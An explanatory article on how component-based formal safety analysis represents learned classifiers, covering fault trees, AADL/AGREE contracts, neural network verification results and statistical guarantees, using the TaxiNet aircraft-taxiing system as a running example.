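# Machine learning components in formal system safety analysis: how component-based models represent and verify them

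## Component models, system safety analysis and learned classifiers

System safety analysis determines how a technical system could harm people, how often that might happen, and whether the design keeps the risk low enough. Formal safety analysis does this on a mathematical model, so that a computer can check every behaviour the model allows. These models usually follow the way engineers build systems, representing an aircraft, train or car as a set of components, such as sensors, computers and actuators, that exchange signals over fixed connections.

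Some of these systems now contain a learned component, meaning a model trained on data, together with the processing before and after it. A typical case is a neural network that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images. The older methods suit learned components poorly because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image, and the network's errors depend on its input data rather than on parts wearing out. To include such a component in a component-based model, some researchers specify a guarantee about its outputs, some replace it with a probabilistic model with measured error rates, and some analyse the network itself, including its weights. The choice determines what analysts can prove and what they must assume.

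### Components, ports and proofs about the whole

A component is a part of a system with declared inputs and outputs, called ports. Its internal workings can stay hidden from the rest of the model. A connection links an output port of one component to an input port of another, and a component can contain smaller components with their own ports. An architecture model describes a system in these terms. Engineers write it in a dedicated language such as AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language) or SysML v2.

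In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) include interfaces, connections and specifications in the architecture model but leave out implementations for scalability. The software model of their example, a small quadcopter, has more than 7,000 lines of AADL and 35 computing threads. The system-level analysis does not need the more than 50,000 lines of underlying C code.

Hiding a component's internals helps when an engineer has to prove a property of the whole system. The engineer gives each component a contract, which states what it needs from its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs, and proves that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, did this for a NASA design in which four computers send parallel signals to each actuator. One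 property they proved is that the average of the four signals stays within fixed limits however many computers fail. The proof relies on a failed channel sending zero and a healthy one multiplying its command by four divided by the number of healthy channels. If one computer fails, the other three each send up to 4/3 of the normal maximum. The sum is then at most four times the maximum, so the average is still no more than the maximum. On a laptop, the system-level proof took 7 seconds, and the proof for a single computer from its own parts took 115 seconds.

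Such proofs can become circular when the connections between components form a loop. Suppose two components feed each other, and each guarantees a positive output as long as its input is positive. Each guarantee then depends on the other, so together they don't prove that either output is positive. AGREE, the tool that Backes and colleagues used, avoids this by putting the components in a fixed order. The proof for a component can use guarantees about the current time step only from components earlier in that order, but it can use guarantees about previous time steps from any component.

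AGREE's chain of proofs ends at the innermost components. It assumes their contracts are true, and engineers have to verify them by other means, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out. This last step is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software, where engineers can turn to the code and its specification.

### From hazards to component budgets

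A hazard is a system condition that can lead to harm, such as a taxiing aircraft being too far from the middle of the taxiway. A safety assessment starts by listing the system's functions and asking what happens if each one fails or malfunctions. The severity of the consequences determines the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability or rate of the event. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes this process for large aircraft in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is the source of the figures below.

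| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | on the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

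The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure, 10⁻⁹, as a target of one accident per ten million hours from all systems together, divided among roughly a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, so a calculated 10⁻⁹ counts for little if experience indicates that the event can happen.

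Engineers use a fault tree to turn the objective for the whole system into a budget for each part. The tree is a logical diagram with the hazard at the top, basic failure events at the bottom, and AND and OR gates in between. In a small tree built from three events in the FAA's worked example, the catastrophic condition occurs on a 2.5-hour flight if failure A happens together with either failure B or failure C.

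- A occurs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so its probability on one flight is 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- B occurs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour but stays hidden for up to 10 hours, so the chance that it is present is 1 × 10⁻⁵.
- C occurs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and shows itself at once, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight.

An OR gate adds small probabilities and an AND gate multiplies them:

5 × 10⁻⁵ × (1 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight

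Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a quarter of the permitted 10⁻⁹. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard.

The same sum can be worked backwards to set a budget for A. If B and C stay as they are, A could occur at up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour before the total reached 10⁻⁹. A second rule is stricter. If a failure can stay hidden for more than one flight, the analyst has to assume that it has already happened, and the rest of the combination may then occur at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour at most. Failure A occurs at twice that rate, so the FAA marks the pair {A, B} as non-compliant even though its product is comfortably small.

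Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If one event can trigger both A and B, the product does not give the probability that both occur. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

Fault trees can also follow the architecture. In a component fault tree, each component has its own tree, and failures pass to the next component through the ports. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared this method with classic fault trees on two anonymized industrial systems. In one of them, a display that combines sensor and GPS data, they tracked "loss of position data" separately from "erroneous position data". The distinction matters for learned components, which rarely fail to produce an output but can produce a wrong one that looks like any other. Höfig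 and colleagues found that changes stayed local and that teams could negotiate failures across their interfaces. However, the conventional tree they generated for the second system was hard to follow, though logically the same as the hand-drawn one, which is a problem if a certification authority wants to read it.

### Deriving the fault tree from a model

An analyst who draws a fault tree by hand has to think of every combination of faults. Model-based safety analysis uses a model checker to find these combinations. A model checker is a program that exhaustively checks whether a model made of states and transitions satisfies a property. If the property fails, the model checker typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in the violation.

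xSAP, a tool from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, is a good example. As Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe it, the engineer supplies a nominal model, which covers only fault-free behaviour, and picks fault modes from a library: a value that sticks, a value that turns random, a signal that ramps down. Each fault can be permanent or come and go. xSAP merges the two into an extended model, in which every fault has a variable that switches it on. The model checker underneath, nuXmv, then searches for the minimal sets of faults that make the hazard reachable.

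Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *xSAP User Manual* (2019) works through an electrical system with three generators, three buses that carry power to the loads, and six circuit breakers. Three of the breakers each connect one generator to its own bus, and the other three connect the buses to one another. In the nominal model, a controller switches the generators and breakers and reroutes power as needed. The fault extension allows generators to stick at "off" permanently and breakers to stick open or closed temporarily. The hazard is that at least one bus has no power.

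xSAP finds 26 minimal cut sets, none with fewer than three faults, 14 with three and 12 with four. One can recover the 14 by hand. A total blackout takes the loss of all three sources, and each source can go in two ways (generator off, or its breaker stuck open), which makes eight combinations. Cutting off a single bus takes the loss of its own source, again in two ways, plus both of its tie breakers stuck open. That adds two combinations for each of three buses. The sets of four are less obvious, and a hand analysis could easily miss some of them.

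xSAP also computes the probability of the hazard when given a probability for each fault. It treats faults as independent unless the engineer declares a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine that hits several parts at once.

A fault library of this kind describes departures from normal behaviour. A neural network can misread an image while running exactly as its developers trained it, so the library does not cover these errors. Information about them usually comes from tests.

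### Classifiers and the confusion matrix

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a finite set of classes. Its developers adjust the function's parameters until its outputs mostly match the known answers for a set of training examples. They then run it on a separate test set, also with known answers, and record the results in a confusion matrix. The matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of test inputs with that combination.

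Here is an invented example: a classifier that decides whether a taxiway image contains an obstacle, tested on 1,000 images.

| | Answer: obstacle | Answer: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: obstacle | 92 | 8 |
| Truth: clear | 18 | 882 |

The first row shows that 100 images contained an obstacle, of which the classifier found 92 and missed 8 (false negatives). The second row shows that 900 images were clear, and the classifier raised an alarm on 18 of them (false positives). Overall accuracy is 974 out of 1,000, or 97.4%, but this figure is of little use for safety because it combines two errors with very different consequences. A false negative may lead to a collision, while a false positive causes a needless stop, which can also be dangerous on a busy runway.

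Dividing each cell by its row total estimates the probability of each answer for a given truth, which gives 8% misses and 2% false alarms. These rates do not depend on how common obstacles are, so they are the natural ones to use in a system model, provided that the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet. Dividing by the column totals gives figures that do depend on how common obstacles are, such as the share of alarms that are real. In the test, where a tenth of the images contained an obstacle, 92 of 110 alarms were real, about 84%. If only one image in a thousand contains an obstacle in operation, the same error rates imply that about 4% of alarms are real.

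### TaxiNet: a network in a control loop

Much of the research on this subject uses the same test case, TaxiNet. Boeing developed this experimental system for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, to keep an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a camera on the right wing looks forward, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a handwritten controller turns the estimate into a steering angle. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line.

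Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, break the system into four parts:

1. The camera turns the true state, meaning position and heading, into an image. Many images can belong to one state, because light and weather vary.
2. The perception network turns the image into an estimate of the state.
3. The controller turns the estimate into a steering action.
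4. The dynamics, a model of how the aircraft moves on the ground, turn the old state and the action into a new state, which the camera then photographs.

The camera and the network together make up perception, and the full cycle is a closed loop. An error in one estimate therefore changes the camera's next image, and later steps may correct the error or make it worse.

Boeing specified two safety properties for this analysis. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, so its cross-track error must stay within 8 metres on either side, and its heading error must stay within 35 degrees, because recovering from a sharper angle would be difficult. Fremont and colleagues used a tighter requirement, also from Boeing, of 1.5 metres from the centre line. That limit concerns how well the system tracks the line, while the 8-metre limit marks the edge of the taxiway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and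 Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats a violation of the allowed lateral offset as the hazard and a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the side, as the consequence. Its scenario is a taxi run at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway in poor visibility.

Later papers still use the test case, but without the original network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) rebuilds the test case in a simulator with a small wheeled robot, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a variant called TinyTaxiNet with a controller that steers in proportion to the two estimated errors.

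TaxiNet outputs numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn it into a classifier by dividing the 16-metre width into five position classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the range of headings into three. Their simplified controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right. The five position classes allow twenty kinds of error instead of two, and their effects on the aircraft differ greatly. The controller responds to "left" and "far left" in the same way, so confusing those two doesn't change the steering. But if the aircraft is on the left, pointing straight ahead, and the network classifies it as on the right, the controller turns it further left, towards the edge.

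## Why learned components are hard to verify at system level

Avionics engineers already apply formal methods to large programs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes complementary tools for this. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their contracts. Astrée checks a whole program, up to a few million lines long, for run-time errors such as invalid arithmetic or reads outside an array. CompCert is a compiler with a computer-checked proof that the binary behaves as the source code does.

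An engineer could run program verification tools on the code of a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The proofs might well succeed, but they would not show whether the network recognises an obstacle, because that depends on the weights, the numbers set during training. A learned component's behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions, which *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists among the main differences from ordinary software.

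### The missing specification

A requirement on a braking controller might read "if the obstacle is closer than 50 metres, brake". Both halves refer to variables in the program, so a tool can check the requirement. The matching requirement on a classifier is "if the image contains an obstacle, answer 'obstacle'". Nobody can write the first half of that as a formula over pixels, because an obstacle may be a fuel truck, a suitcase or a deer, near or far, half hidden or in shadow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions rather than pixels.

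Developers of learned components supply labelled examples instead of a written specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quote the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. However, a set of labelled images defines the right answer only for the images in it. Even those answers can be uncertain, because two people labelling the same image may disagree about, for example, whether a plastic bag on the taxiway is an obstacle. When labels conflict, no classifier can agree with all of them, so some error remains however good the training is.

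Image inputs are a bigger obstacle to verification than learning itself. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, instead takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft. A range of these numbers corresponds to a set of real situations, so engineers could write ten properties specifying which advice is acceptable in which situation, and verification tools can now check all ten.

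### The sensor and the environment

A property such as "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" is about positions and headings, while the network's input is an image. To connect the two, an analyst needs a statement that for every state of the aircraft and every condition of light, weather and ground, the camera image leads the network to an acceptable estimate. The network is available as a file, but someone has to model the camera and the physical conditions that determine the image.

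One workaround is to train a second network that produces an image from a given state, as a benchmark based on the taxiing problem does. The benchmark's combined network takes four inputs: the cross-track position, the heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. Verification is far easier with four inputs than with thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only the images that the second network can produce. If no setting of the two numbers produces fresh tyre marks or glare on a puddle, the proof does not apply to images that contain them.

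*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists the unpredictable environment and black-box components among the main obstacles to verification, and describes two projects that faced them. In the first, an underwater vehicle follows a pipe using sonar, without GPS and in currents that are only partly known. Its developers verified parts of the closed loop and the network that interprets the sonar images, but they also needed calculations during operation to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings. In the second, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, and tests on physical hardware exposed gaps in some that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

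### What a network verifier proves

Local robustness is the usual substitute for a full specification of an image classifier. The analyst picks one image and a small distance ε, and asks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. A common choice is 2/255, which lets each value change by up to two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

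Testing cannot settle the question, since the number of such images is astronomically large. A verifier calculates with ranges instead. Here is an invented network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output m:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

A positive m means "obstacle", and the verifier must show that m is positive for all x between −1 and 1. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1 on this range, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too weak because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which never happens. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0, so m is at least 0.5. The same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, which completes the proof.

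The strongest current tools use a method called branch and bound, combining a much tighter version of these bounds with systematic splitting, and run both on graphics processors. In a large network, many neurons may need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases, which is why verifiers run out of time.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Neural network verification tools compete each year in VNN-COMP. In each instance, a tool has a set time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,373 instances in 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, decided 3,108.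 In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 instances in 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The properties go well beyond local robustness, as this selection from 2026 indicates:

| Benchmark | Size (weights per network) | Property | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable advice throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
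| Collins, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, and output ranges for given input ranges | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN, generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | The image shows the vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |

The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. The winner scored points on every main benchmark, including VGGNet16, although some of that benchmark's tasks change only one pixel. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The cGAN networks, for example, are large but have only five inputs. The CIFAR-100 figure also understates what the tools can verify, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, left out images that a simpler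 method could verify.

More modern designs appear as scaled-down versions. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

A verdict also depends on the verifier and the hardware. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. The 2026 competition rules accept a counterexample as a refutation only if it works exactly in a fixed reference environment. Ladner and colleagues also recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Such errors matter for aircraft software, and Urban and Miné conclude from industrial practice that a verification method should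 be sound, including in its treatment of rounding. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Why local proofs do not add up

A robustness proof establishes that the network's answer does not change near one image, but not that the answer is right. If the network misses a suitcase in the original image, a valid proof may show that it also misses the suitcase in every similar image.

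Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the 2026 competition was trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 8,354 of 10,000 test images correctly at ε = 2/255, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 6,604 of these. The verifier ran out of time on 658 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At ε = 8/255, a network of the same design reached only 57% ordinary accuracy and 35% certified accuracy.

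The 66% figure combines 6,604 proofs, each covering only images within two brightness steps of a test image at every pixel. The next image the camera takes will almost never be that close to a test image, since a passing cloud is enough to change most pixels by more than two steps. None of the proofs then applies to it, so for that image the 66% is only a statistical estimate.

Covering all the relevant images with separate proofs would be impractical. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, changes images through small physical movements of the camera, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Even if one proof could cover both ranges at once, the 16-metre width of the taxiway would need 800,000 position intervals, and headings from −35 to 35 degrees would need 140,000. That makes 112 billion combinations for a single state of the light and weather. At one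 second per proof, a single machine would need about 3,500 years. Wider intervals would reduce the number of proofs, but more of them would fail because the range of each pixel would also widen.

Failed proofs are just as hard to interpret. A counterexample may be an image that no camera would take, or the error may be harmless, as when TaxiNet confuses "left" with "far left" and the controller steers the same way. Local robustness is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe system, but checking it still helps engineers find weak points in a network and compare training methods. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the surrounding system.

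### A fixed network and a random stream of inputs

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure, such as a relay wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate its rate from experience. A systematic failure comes from a design flaw and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Software failures, including those of trained networks, are systematic. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, but once developers freeze the weights, the network gives the same answer for the same image, apart from rounding differences. A second copy of the network would therefore misread the same images as the first.

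A fault tree nevertheless needs a probability for "the network misses the obstacle". The randomness has to come from the inputs. Nobody knows in advance which images an aircraft will meet, but some are more likely than others, and engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues use it to define the network's error rate:

error rate = Σₓ p(x) · [N(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of encountering image x, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 when N(x) and f(x) differ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the probability of encountering an image that the network gets wrong. They equate this probability with the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure in IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems.

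The error rate therefore depends on both the network and the profile. Suppose a network fails on every image with low sun on a wet taxiway, and on no others. If such images make up 1% of the total at a desert airport and 8% at a northern one, those are also the network's error rates at the two airports. Real networks behave similarly. One traffic-sign classifier in the 2026 competition was 96% accurate on German signs, 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs, counting only sign types that the datasets share.

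Converting an error rate per image into a rate per hour takes a further assumption about how the errors are spread over time. At one image per second and one error per thousand images, the average is 3.6 errors per hour. These could be isolated errors, or they could come from one six-minute spell of glare every hundred hours that causes 360 wrong answers in a row. The average is the same, but the second pattern is far more likely to end in an accident. It is also the more realistic assumption, because successive camera images resemble one another.

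### Feedback and retraining

In a closed loop, each answer affects the next image, so the location of errors matters as well as their number. If tyre marks between 3 and 4 metres right of the centre line made TaxiNet answer "left", the controller would steer every aircraft that drifted into that strip further right, towards the edge. Only about 6% of the images in a test set spread evenly across the 16-metre width would come from the strip, so the network could still score 94%. If the same number of errors were scattered at random across the taxiway, a correct command would usually follow each wrong one.

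Feedback also means that the operational profile is not fixed. The camera rarely sees the strip with the tyre marks if the controller keeps the aircraft near the centre line, but sees it often if the controller lets the aircraft drift. The probabilities p(x) therefore depend on the controller and on the network itself. An error rate measured on recorded images may be wrong for the system that uses the network, even if the weather and the airport are the same.

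Developers also retrain networks, often to fix errors found in operation, and a proof about a network applies only to the weights it was proved for. In the invented example above, m was 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ and never fell below 0.5. If retraining changes the output to 1.5 − 1.6h₁ − 1.6h₂, then m is −0.1 at x = 1 and the property is false. Real retraining changes many weights at once, and a higher test-set score does not guarantee that a property proved earlier still holds.

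Changing a network can make it harder to verify even when it still computes the same function. Relusplitter, a program used to create competition tasks, makes such changes. After an update, a property might therefore still hold but be too hard to prove. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new language for properties, allows several networks in one property, which could help engineers compare an old version with its replacement. Proofs about the rest of the system can remain valid after retraining if they rely only on a contract for the network, but engineers have to show again that the new version meets the contract.

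### What standards assume

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers write requirements, derive code from them and verify the code against them. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be, and developers do not normally assign the software a failure probability. According to Urban and Miné, the DO-333 supplement accepts sound formal methods as evidence. A result about source code counts as evidence about the binary only if the compilation is also covered. A neural network fits this process poorly because its individual weights cannot be traced to detailed requirements.

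The older safety standards, IEC 61508 and its road-vehicle counterpart ISO 26262, have a related gap. Bensalem and colleagues explain that both focus on hazards from malfunctions. A learned component can misread an image without malfunctioning in this sense. ISO 21448 addresses such cases for cars, where hazards arise from limited performance or an incomplete specification while everything works as designed. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues judged that the available standards offered only high-level principles and did not specify concrete methods.

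Guidance written for learned components has followed. Delseny and colleagues, a group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, limited their 2021 analysis to networks that stop learning before they enter service. They named probabilistic assessment, specifiability and verifiability among seven main challenges. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work on a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. In it, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for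 trustworthy AI. The consultation is a step towards rules but is not binding by itself.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner and with less consensus than a full international standard.

### Whether to replace proofs with statistics

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that deterministic guarantees, which exclude failure altogether, are infeasible in practice for systems with learned components. Their main reason is the uncertainty of the environment. They add that failures of neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to believe in a perfect one, and that verifiers cannot cope with networks of realistic size. They propose a statistical guarantee instead:

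P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here the error is the network's probability of a wrong answer in operation, ε is the highest acceptable value, and δ limits the risk that the data behind the estimate were misleading. To establish the guarantee, the paper proposes a run-time monitor that compares each new input with groups of earlier inputs on which the network did well or badly. One calculation bounds the error within a group, and another bounds how often new inputs fall outside all the groups. The paper leaves combining the two bounds to future work, so it outlines the guarantee without fully deriving it.

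Their argument about size has weakened since 2023. They put the limit of methods that compute approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but verifiers can now decide some properties of VGGNet16, which has more than three million in its first layer alone. Their argument about the environment is stronger, because faster verification doesn't provide a formula for what counts as an obstacle or a complete model of the camera.

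Very low error rates are hard to establish by statistical testing. If a network makes no error on n independent inputs, an analyst can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 labelled images, which is easy, but showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. The images also have to be independent and come from the real operational profile, and both conditions are hard to meet in a closed loop. Bensalem and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend a guarantee for each input, instead of one for the network as a whole, where perception failures may be correlated with failures of other components.

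Formal verification is feasible for some learned components, so "infeasible" is also too sweeping as a general description. The ACAS Xu results are deterministic proofs over whole ranges of meaningful inputs, though they don't cover errors in the sensors that supply those inputs. Zheng and colleagues suggest using formal reasoning for the components and interfaces whose correctness engineers can specify, and tests and run-time monitoring for the rest. For a system like TaxiNet, engineers could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as the estimated position meets a stated error limit, then gather statistical evidence on how often the estimate meets that limit. This approach seems more promising because it keeps proofs where they are possible and confines the uncertainty to one explicit assumption about perception.

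## How architecture languages describe a classifier and its contract

Engineers have to write an assumption about perception into the system model before they can use it in a proof. Depending on the language, they can express it as the type of a port, a tag on a component, a contract or a description of the network itself. The choice determines how much of the assumption a tool can check.

### Ports, types and tags

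In MontiArc, an architecture language from RWTH Aachen University, every port has a type. *MontiArc* (Haber, Ringert and Rumpe, 2012) uses the example of a health app with a barcode scanner that takes an `Image` as input and outputs a `String`. The scanner may contain further components or Java code, and the rest of the model is the same either way.

MontiArc's tools check that each receiving port has the same type as the sending port or a more general one. A scanner that misreads every barcode passes this check, because a wrong barcode is still a string. The type of a classifier's output port can rule out answers that aren't on the list of classes, but not the choice of a wrong class from the list.

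EmbeddedMontiArc and MontiAnna, two later languages from Aachen, allow a neural network inside such a component. The engineer specifies the network's layers, and a generator produces the code for training and running it. Port types can include an image's dimensions and range of values, so the tools can detect connections with mismatched dimensions before training starts, but this check does not show whether the trained network recognises images correctly.

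In SysML v2, a camera or a classifier is a "part" with ports, attributes and constraints. Zhang, Li and Yue (2026), in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, add tags for uncertainty, based on a recent standard from the Object Management Group, which also publishes SysML. In their model of an adaptive cruise control, this line describes the cameras:

`«IndeterminacySource<isr>» part cameras defined by Camera[*];`

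`isr` stands for insufficient resolution, meaning that the camera data may be too imprecise to capture the scene. The model describes the radar in more detail, with an attribute for being blocked. A blocked radar leads to a transition, marked as a high collision risk, in which the car keeps waiting for a signal, so an engineer can trace the cause to its effect. The camera tag has no error rate or link to a wrong distance estimate, so for now it only informs human readers. Zhang and colleagues tried the notation on seven case studies and found it expressive enough. They think it could support an analysis of how uncertainty spreads through a system, but say that this still needs empirical evidence.

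### A classifier with a contract in AADL

AADL also has typed ports, and AGREE extends it with contracts. Here is an invented classifier that warns of obstacles on a taxiway:

```
system ObstacleClassifier
  features
    image      : in data port Image;
    visibility : in data port Float;
    obstacle   : in data port Boolean;
    alarm      : out data port Boolean;
  annex agree {**
    assume "good visibility" : visibility > 200.0;
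    guarantee "no missed obstacle" : obstacle => alarm;
  **};
end ObstacleClassifier;
```

The text in quotation marks is only a label. AGREE reads the formulas after it, which mean that if visibility has always been above 200 metres, the alarm is on whenever there is an obstacle.

The `obstacle` port exists only in the model, not on the aircraft. It carries the truth about whether an obstacle is within 60 metres, and the contract needs it because no formula over pixels can replace it. The `image` port appears in neither formula, so AGREE analyses only how the classifier's answer relates to the truth, not the images themselves.

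AGREE can also check whether a contract contradicts itself and whether any component could meet it. These checks find mistakes in ordinary requirements but are weak for a classifier. A component that always raises the alarm would meet the contract above. If the engineer adds a second guarantee, that there is no alarm without an obstacle, AGREE will still find the contract achievable because a component could copy the `obstacle` port to the `alarm` port, whereas a real network receives only the image.

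Writing the contract is useful in itself because it forces engineers to be precise. In the flight control project, Backes and colleagues started from a requirement that the system "detect and mitigate" faults, which was too vague to formalise. They refined it into statements that AGREE could check, such as the limit on the average actuator signal. A requirement such as "reliably detects obstacles" would also have to specify which obstacles, at what distance, and how soon.

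### Three contracts that imply a system requirement

Suppose the aircraft must stop at least 10 metres before any obstacle. The classifier processes ten images per second and passes its alarm to a controller, which operates the brake. The three components have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Visibility above 200 m | The alarm is on whenever an obstacle is within 60 m |
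| Controller | Nothing | Within 0.1 s of an alarm it commands full braking, and holds it until the aircraft stops; commands always lie between 0 and 1 |
| Brake | Commands between 0 and 1, dry taxiway | From 0.4 s after a full command, the aircraft slows by at least 2 m/s every second |

AGREE must first show that every assumption holds. The controller's guarantee satisfies the brake's assumption about commands. No component can guarantee good visibility or a dry taxiway, so these become assumptions of the whole system. The system also has to assume that the aircraft taxis at no more than 10 m/s and that obstacles stand still and are at least 60 metres away when they first appear.

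The controller and the brake take 0.5 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers at most 5 metres. Braking from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres. The aircraft therefore stops within 30 metres, with 30 metres to spare, so the requirement holds.

The proof follows the basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning. For two components M₁ and M₂, a property P and an assumption A:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

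Here M₂ is the classifier and A is its guarantee about alarms. M₁ is the controller and brake together, and P is the requirement to stop in time. The proof of M₁ does not refer to the network itself.

The aircraft in the example needs to stop only 10 metres before the obstacle, so it could travel another 20 metres, or 2 seconds at full speed, before the first alarm. It would still stop in time if the classifier missed the obstacle in 20 images in a row. "At least one alarm within 2 seconds" is a much easier guarantee to meet than "an alarm on every image", and existing methods can compute such weaker conditions automatically.

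### Why loops need care

The basic rule works in one direction, from the classifier to the rest of the system, but in a closed loop their guarantees depend on each other. Suppose TaxiNet guarantees an estimate within 5 metres of the true position, but only while the aircraft is on the taxiway, because its training images come from there. The controller guarantees that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but only while the estimates are that accurate.

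This argument is still sound because the aircraft takes time to move. If it starts on the taxiway, the first estimate is good. That estimate keeps the aircraft on the taxiway for the next step, so the second estimate is good too, and so on. This is a proof by induction over time. It would fail if each guarantee depended on the other at the same instant, as with the two components that each need a positive input, because neither could be established first.

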